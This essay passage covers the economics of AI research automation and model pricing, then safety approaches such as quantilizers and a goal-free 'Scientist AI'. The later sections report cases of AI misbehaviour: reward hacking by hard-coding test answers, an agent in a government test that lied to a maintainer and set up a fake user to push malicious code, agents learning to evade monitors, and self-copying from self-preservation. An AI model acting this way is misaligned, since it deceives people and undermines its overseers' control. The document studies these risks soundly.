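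The 20% figure may also understate research's contribution. Firms buy new machines partly because somebody invented better ones, so research arguably deserves some of the credit for capital deepening. If it gets half of that credit, as it does for total factor productivity, its share of growth rises from about 20% to about 46%. Erdil and Barnett anticipated objections of this kind, pointing out that even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, 1% more research spending would raise output by about 0.3%, half the effect of 1% more labour.

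However, on their figures, an extra dollar would add roughly four times as much output if spent on research as on labour in general. A 1% increase in research labour would cost a twentieth as much as a 1% increase in all labour, and on their main estimate it would raise output by a fifth as much. This calculation is crude because research also needs equipment and can take decades to pay off. Automating all ordinary labour would still add more in total, because there is so much of it. Most of the extra output from research would also go to people who hadn't spent the dollar, so the calculation measures social value rather than the spender's own return.

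The value of research depends on the best idea rather than the average one, so an AI system that is sometimes brilliant but often wrong might become worth buying for research before anyone would trust it with routine work such as payroll.

Top researchers are also expensive. An agent that costs $100 an hour to run is too expensive to replace a clerk who costs $25, but it would save money replacing a researcher who costs $300. This argument applies mainly while AI is expensive and computing power is scarce. Once the same agent costs $8 an hour, it can compete for the clerk's work too.

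AI companies have a special reason to automate research, because they can use it to improve their own models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that this is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Erdil and Barnett doubt that automating AI research would lead to runaway progress, because the research needs experiments as well as ideas. They cite an estimate of how easily American manufacturers can substitute labour for machines. If ideas are equally hard to substitute for experiments in AI research, and the two matter equally, then unlimited ideas with no more experiments would speed it up only about fivefold. That would still be an enormous gain for a company trying to stay ahead of its competitors, even if believers in an intelligence explosion would consider it modest.

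### An economic model of routine and new answers

*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models an economy with two kinds of knowledge worker, routine workers who apply known answers and "geniuses" who work out new ones.

In the model, every question is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and someone already knows the answer to the question at 0.5. Questions close together have similar answers, so uncertainty grows with distance from the known question. If you know how long to bake a one-kilogram loaf, you can make a good guess about a slightly bigger one, but that knowledge barely helps with a wedding cake.

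A perfect answer is worth 1. At a distance d from the known answer, a routine worker's guess is worth 1 − d/q, where q is the distance at which guessing stops being worthwhile. A genius always gets the exact answer, but this takes more effort further from what is known, so the answer's net value is 1 − ηd², where η measures how much effort new knowledge takes. Agrawal and colleagues assume that η is at least as high for an AI genius as for a human one. The table shows an example in which q is 0.25 and η is 2 for a human genius and 3 for an AI genius.

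| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Before AI, human geniuses are scarce, so a manager assigns them to the questions where they add the most over a routine worker. They add 0.38 at a distance of 0.10, 0.88 at 0.25 and 0.68 at 0.40. They are therefore best used on questions just beyond what routine workers can handle, rather than on the most remote ones.

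Then AI geniuses become available in unlimited supply. In the short run, managers don't move the routine workers. AI takes over the nearer questions that human geniuses were answering and starts answering others that nobody was. Human geniuses move to more distant questions, because their advantage over AI grows from 0.06 at a distance of 0.25 to 0.16 at 0.40.

In the long run, managers reassign the routine work too, and AI takes over all of it, because the AI genius in the table does better than the routine worker everywhere except at the known answer, where they tie. Agrawal and colleagues show that this happens whenever η for AI is no higher than 1/q². In the example that limit is 16, so producing new knowledge could be eight times as hard for AI as for a human genius, and AI would still displace every routine worker.

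This result depends on AI costing nothing to run on easy questions. If every AI answer cost an extra 0.1, routine workers would still answer the questions within about 0.025 of the known answer, where their guesses are already nearly perfect.

In the same example, suppose there are no human geniuses and questions arise equally often all along the line. Routine workers then produce a total value of 0.25, and replacing them with AI geniuses raises it to 0.75. Of this 0.5 gain, about 0.22 comes from better answers to questions that routine workers were already answering, and about 0.28 comes from answering questions that nobody was answering before.

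But the questions in most offices are probably spread unevenly. If 90% fall within the routine workers' range, nearly 88% of the gain comes from that range. Most of the commercial value of being able to work out new answers could therefore come from answering ordinary questions more accurately.

The model leaves out one of the main benefits of discovery, that other people can build on it. Agrawal and colleagues call the knowledge their geniuses create "ephemeral" because it answers one question and then disappears. In reality, a published answer becomes another known point on the line, and routine workers can then answer the questions around it. Including this would raise the social value of discovery, though not necessarily the discoverer's income.

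### Who gets paid when AI is plentiful

In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a comment on the paper, Garicano (2025) argues that income goes to whoever owns what is scarce. While there is more useful work than computing power to do it, computing power sells for a good price, and people earn money partly by saving computing power. If computing power outgrows the supply of work, and AI can do the work without a person, the price of using AI falls to zero. The income then goes to whoever controls the work, such as a firm with loyal customers. If every task still needs a person to approve it or take responsibility, the income goes to people instead.

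Radiology is Garicano's example of a field where AI still needs people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". A year later, an AI model beat radiologists on some tests. But by 2025, radiologists' pay and the demand for them had reached record highs, because hospitals still needed someone to deal with unusual cases and take legal responsibility.

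The supply of work isn't fixed either. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of completing a task worth $100, and a firm must spend $30 to define the task, supply the data and check the result. In Garicano's model, firms keep creating such tasks until computing power is scarce, and then pay $50 per task for it. If those steps cost $90 instead, nobody creates the task. Preparation can also limit the value of brilliant answers. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes Agrawal and Gans's warning that an AI's solutions may persuade people on paper "but fail in production because of data quality, governance, or human factors".

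So even extremely useful AI may earn its maker nothing. That would be good for the firms using it, but disastrous for a company that had borrowed money to train it.

### Old knowledge and new knowledge as products

Cunningham (2026) argues in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* that AI companies will sell new knowledge differently from old. A knowledge-sharing model gives people what some expert already knows. It is most useful to beginners and to people working outside their own field, such as a doctor with a legal question, and it makes experts' knowledge less scarce. One query can tell you what an expert would think, so asking a hundred times adds little. The natural way to sell such a model is cheaply and to everyone.

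A knowledge-creating model, which has learned from tests against the real world, can go beyond what experts know. Using billions of tokens on one problem can then make sense if the solution is useful to many people. But a buyer will usually pay much more for a solution no one else has. Cunningham therefore expects AI companies to use their discoveries themselves or license them to partners, rather than sell everyone access to the model that makes them.

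He reasons from a simple model in which total output depends on the best available method, but profit depends on the gap between the best method and the second best. Suppose 101 people can make chairs. Ana's method makes 10 chairs per person per day, and the next-best method makes 8. Ana hires the other 100 people and has to pay each of them 8 chairs a day, because they could make that many with the next-best method. The group makes 1,010 chairs a day, and Ana's profit is 2 chairs per employee, or 200.

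If an AI model teaches everyone Ana's method, output stays at 1,010 but her profit disappears, because everyone can now make 10 chairs a day without her. If a model discovers a method that makes 12 chairs a day and only Ana gets it, output rises to 1,212 and her profit to 400. If the AI company publishes the new method, output also rises to 1,212, but nobody makes a profit from it. In this example, secrecy changes who gets the gain from the discovery but not the total gain to society.

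The example understates the value of sharing knowledge because it assumes everyone can go and work for whoever has the best method. In reality, the support agents who learned from their best colleagues solved more problems. Cunningham acknowledges that sharing applies mostly to knowledge people use in their own work. Secrecy also does more harm outside the example because it stops others from building on a discovery.

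He adds, more speculatively, that a huge number of practical problems reduce to perhaps a few dozen deep ones. For instance, scheduling nurses and routing delivery vans can lead to the same kind of mathematical puzzle. If he is right, AI companies should spend heavily on the deep problems and then solve everyday ones very cheaply. He also predicts a rush for patents, including on discoveries that someone would soon have made anyway.

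There is still little evidence of exclusive sales. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing" would develop as AI moved into science. But the companies gave away their best-known discoveries of the year, perhaps because a famous proof is worth more as advertising than as a product. Anthropic does restrict access to its Mythos models, but it appears to do so for safety in biology and computer security rather than to sell a secret. Cunningham's other prediction, that companies would use discoveries themselves, has more support. Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of its own models, and Anthropic's business plan relies on AI that improves AI.

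### Cheaper models and the price of being ahead

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 13 each year. At that rate, an answer that costs $1 today will cost about 8 cents in a year and just over half a cent in two. The answer will be just as useful, but selling it will be far less profitable.

Revenue from AI can grow even as prices fall. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. According to Sacra, the company estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. But its total revenue grew by 47%, because customers used the models much more. Cheaper answers make more tasks worth doing, so selling ordinary capability can remain a large business for a long time.

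It is harder to keep competitors out of that business. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so many firms can sell the same one, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of the computing. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said some open models were just as good.

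Competitors can also copy a better model by training on its answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Fried reports that some outside experts believe much of this rule-breaking was distillation, which would mean Anthropic earns money from competitors who are narrowing its lead.

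Suppose a correct answer to some task is worth $100 and a wrong one is worth nothing. One model is right 95% of the time, and another is right 90% of the time and costs 20 cents per task. The cheaper model leaves the buyer with an average of $89.80, so the buyer will pay up to $5.20 for the better one. If the cheaper model catches up, no one will pay more than 20 cents for either. The task is still worth $100, but the company selling the first model has lost nearly all of its margin. Ana's profit depends on the same gap between best and second best.

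Real prices fit this pattern reasonably well. Anthropic charges $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Fried describes an investment in the company as partly a bet that its models will stay good enough to justify premium prices while cheap ones improve. The company's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Mowshowitz thinks this was probably because its models had become less impressive compared with OpenAI's. That is weak evidence, since he also mentions a possible seasonal dip and customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data.

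A company can also have an advantage other than a better model. PitchBook (2026), an investment-research firm, argued that Anthropic's protection from competitors "is not the benchmark" but Claude Code, which many companies have built into the way they produce software. Replacing it would take time and money even if a rival's model were slightly better. But Sacra reports that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them after each new release, so switching can't be very hard for all of them.

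Much of the money doesn't stay with the AI companies. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion of its $17 billion in revenue on computing and infrastructure, including the cost of developing new models, and made an operating loss of $567 million. This fits Garicano's model for periods when computing power is scarce. Competitors may find it harder to match a company's supply of chips than the quality of its AI model.

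The evidence suggests that ordinary capability stays useful, but high margins depend on having something rivals lack. Those rivals are mostly other AI companies, and a model can be ahead of theirs without outperforming people. A patent, by contrast, requires an invention that is new to everyone. Stockfish plays far better chess than any person, yet anyone can download it for free. Claude Fable 5.1 fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its employees, but Anthropic can still charge five times as much for it as for Sonnet 5.5.

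## Could AI be kept close to human behaviour for safety and still be useful?

Competition pushes AI companies to train their models well past imitation, and some safety researchers think this is dangerous. A system that does what a person might have done will sometimes cause harm, but mostly in ways people already know how to notice and deal with. Trial and error can produce unfamiliar behaviour, because it reinforces whatever scores well, including methods nobody foresaw.

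### Scoring well in ways nobody wanted

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) defines reward hacking as actions that earn a high reward but that the designers didn't intend. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score in a boat-racing game. It circled repeatedly, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. That agent had no concept of a reward, but a current language model can reason about how someone will grade its work. In one of Meinke's examples, a model could make a program pass its tests by writing the expected answers into the code. It refrains because a grader would probably notice, so its good behaviour may last only as long as the grader can catch such cheating.

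Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human ratings, said in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes the worry that such training rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. In an interview that month, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. Both forecasts are one expert's guesses about an event with no precedent. By Patel's summary, he thinks better graders will help with the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has better than even odds of controlling an AI far more capable than people.

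Christiano's example was a test that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran earlier in the year. A Claude agent trying to complete a challenge posted malicious code to a public software project. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent lied about the code and set up a fake user to argue for it. The model's safeguards against hacking were switched off for the test, and the institute says no harm resulted. The agent pursued its assigned goal by means nobody wanted, much as a model gaming its reward would. But this happened in a test rather than in training, so it can't show which rewards, if any, taught the model to act this way.

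*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains how training could produce such behaviour even in a model that seems to understand the rules. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for completing a task and loses 10 if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If it obeys the rule, it succeeds half the time and averages 5 points. If it breaks the rule, it succeeds 90% of the time and the monitor catches it 20% of the time, for an average of 7. Training then favours breaking the rule. A monitor that caught half of all violations would reduce the average for breaking the rule to 4, so obeying would score higher, but further training might teach the agent to evade the monitor.

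Baum applies this argument to the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack. An analysis of incentives can explain why training might favour such an attack, but it can't establish whether training caused this one.

### Predicting people under better conditions

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a model that only predicts could be used to do difficult work. They considered this the safest known way to get human-level and "slightly superhuman" abilities from language models. They treated a prompt as evidence about the world. The model continues the prompt by predicting what else that world would contain, so the user has to describe conditions under which people would produce something good.

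Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment means getting AI to pursue the goals its designers intend). It wrote that there was no single solution, as most articles with that title probably would. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, the model wrote a text presented as a full solution. They couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt. GPT-3.5 had also been trained on human ratings, so it wasn't a pure predictor.

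With stronger conditions, a user could show the model a record of a researcher starting a project and ask for the results a year later, or ask what specialists will have written by 2050. The answer might be something nobody has written yet, even though people could have taken every step towards it. However, to predict the results of a year's work, the model may have to do much of that work itself.

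Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a model predicting only what people might write today won't do a task better than anyone alive plausibly could, even if it has the ability. Asking it to predict what future people might write raises the limit, but only to what some person might one day produce. That still allows a lot, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a person might eventually have found without AI, but it would rule out chess at Stockfish's level.

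Asking for something too impressive can also make the model imitate the wrong author. Suppose a person has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a brilliant solution this year, and an unsafe AI has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the prompt says such a solution exists, a good predictor will give a 99% chance that the AI wrote it, and will continue the text as that AI would. Questions about 2050 have the same problem, because AI may be writing much of the research by then. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer to predict people working without AI. That is hard to arrange with a prompt, because the model can only treat the prompt as evidence, which could be fake.

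### An exact compromise

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that limits in advance how far a system can depart from human behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her "quantilizer", which she presented at a workshop in 2016. The quantilizer starts with the actions a person might take and the probability of each. It ranks them by expected usefulness and keeps actions from the top of the ranking until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction, q. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by the original probabilities.

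If q is 1, the system imitates people. As q approaches 0, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action that a person might take. Taylor avoids making q too small because the highest-scoring action may exploit a mistake in the scoring, like the boat going round in circles.

Suppose a person would take a certain action with probability p. If the action is among those kept, the quantilizer takes it with probability p/q, since dividing by q makes the kept probabilities add up to 1. Otherwise it never takes the action. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets a probability below p/q.) So the quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as a person to take any given action.

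To get the expected harm, multiply each action's harm by its probability and add up the results. Write P(a) for the probability that a person takes action a, Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability and c(a) for the harm, which is never negative. Because Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every action,

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a)c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the system imitated people. With q = 0.1, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster becomes at most 1 in 100. For example, if there are 1,000 equally likely plans and one is disastrous, the quantilizer chooses at random from the best 100. The disastrous plan has a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen if it is among them, and no chance otherwise. The bound is attractive because it holds even if nobody knows which plan is disastrous. According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that no other method does better at its goal while giving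 the same guarantee.

The same arithmetic limits the benefits, so the method suits ordinary work much better than discovery. If one human-like plan in a million would solve a famous problem, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose it at most once in 100,000 tries. To choose it reliably, q has to be about one in a million. The upper limit on the probability of the 1 in 1,000 disaster is then 1,000, which gives no protection because a probability can't exceed 1. But if people do a routine job really well one time in ten and the score ranks those cases highest, q = 0.1 is enough to get excellent work every time.

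A rough version is easy to build. A model that imitates people writes ten answers, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. An answer must appear to be chosen, and it is at most ten times as likely to appear in ten tries as in one, so the harm grows at most tenfold here too. But a one-in-a-million version would need about a million answers for each decision. Training a network to make such choices directly is harder, and a contributor to a discussion in Forethought's newsletter called it an open problem.

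### Where the guarantee runs out

Work usually takes many decisions, and a quantilizer that makes them one at a time can end up far from human behaviour. With q = 0.1, each choice can be ten times as likely as it would be for a person, so a sequence of two can be 100 times as likely and a sequence of ten can be 10 billion times as likely. Ordinary steps can add up to something harmful, as when keystrokes that programmers make every day produce a computer virus. The tenfold limit still holds if the system ranks whole plans instead of single steps, but it must then choose a plan before it knows how anyone will respond.

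The bound also assumes that the list of actions is human-like and that people in the same position would seldom do serious harm. Even then, average harm can be small only because large harms and benefits cancel out. Suppose the side effects of a fund manager's usual trades cost clients $100 per trade in half of cases and gain them $100 in the other half. A system that copies the manager does no harm on average. But if the score ignores side effects and happens to favour the harmful trades, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will make only those and lose clients $100 every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that when the score can miss unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

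Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately bad scores. A hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward instead of moving forward, and a car was rewarded for being far to the right instead of reaching a finish line. The third task was a pinball game where players can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Agents trained by trial and error on these scores fell over, parked on the right-hand hill and trapped the ball.

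The quantilizers learned from between 380 and 3,835 recordings of people playing, depending on the task, and did better than the trial-and-error agents on all three tasks. But they beat plain imitation only with the robot, and did somewhat worse than it with the car and with pinball, the one task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey notes that the networks only approximated a true quantilizer and had only a sample of what people might do, so these results may not count against the theory. The experiments support staying close to human behaviour when the score is flawed more than they support using quantilizers to improve on that behaviour.

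### Human faults in a faster machine

Imitating people can also make an AI dangerous. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a model trained on human text learns to imitate both people who lie, seek power and protect themselves and people who don't. A prompt can bring out any of these characters, and developers can't anticipate every prompt. The fake user in the British test is an old human trick, so a system could have learned it by imitation alone.

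Human faults may be worse in a machine. An AI agent with the ordinary human tendency to preserve itself might make copies of itself, which a person can't do. Bengio and colleagues add that many copies could work in parallel and exchange information much faster than people can, so the group could be far more capable than the people it imitates. Even without that tendency, a system that makes many decisions could turn rare human errors into frequent ones. If people cause a certain accident once in a million decisions, a system with the same error rate that makes a million decisions a day will cause it about once a day.

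### A predictor without goals

For these reasons, Bengio and colleagues want to avoid both imitation and rewards. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, rather than predict what a person would say about it. If its training data included the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system would record that someone had written this and treat whether it is true as a separate question. The system would have no goals of its own. People could use it to suggest explanations and design experiments, or to check the actions of other AI agents and block the dangerous ones. Because its design doesn't rely on staying close to human behaviour, human ability wouldn't, in principle, limit what it could discover.

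In the main recent result, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) proved that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that does serious harm through hidden goals of its own. A guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the estimated odds of harm too far above the odds if the system doesn't answer. The predictor itself estimates these odds, so a dangerous one would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way to get past the guardrail. Training doesn't encourage this, because it never rewards the predictor for what happens after it answers.

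To see why coordination matters, suppose a harmful plan needs 40 separate errors, and each has an even chance of happening by accident. If the errors are independent, all 40 will happen about once in a trillion times. But a single mistaken belief could cause all of them at once. The theorem assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training might produce by accident, so the argument depends on how well that assumption can be justified.

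The theorem doesn't cover mistakes that an honest predictor makes because it has too little data, or people who misuse the predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify what a method for separating claims from facts must achieve, but don't supply a finished method. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to build the system, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will first serve as a guardrail for other companies' models. Scientist AI would then be a monitor of the kind Baum describes, and if a company kept training an agent under it, the agent might learn to get past it.

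### What caution costs a developer

Models trained with any of these methods have to compete with models trained without such limits. Reinforcement learning brings large gains in mathematics and programming, and a company that gave them up could lose customers to one that didn't. A company gives up less by staying close to human behaviour when the score used in training is a poor measure of what the buyer wants, because an agent that pursues such a score may do worse than one that copies competent people. A company that sells customer support or bookkeeping might lose little by staying close to good human work.

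Keeping AI close to human behaviour sacrifices the most usefulness in research, where a rare success can make up for many failures. Suppose two companies use AI to rank the same human-like plans, but one picks at random from the top 10% (q = 0.1) and the other from the top 0.1% (q = 0.001). The second company is 100 times as likely to pick a brilliant plan at the very top of the ranking, but also 100 times as likely to pick a disastrous plan that scores just as well. It would keep the income from the brilliant plan, while other people may suffer most of the harm from the disastrous one.
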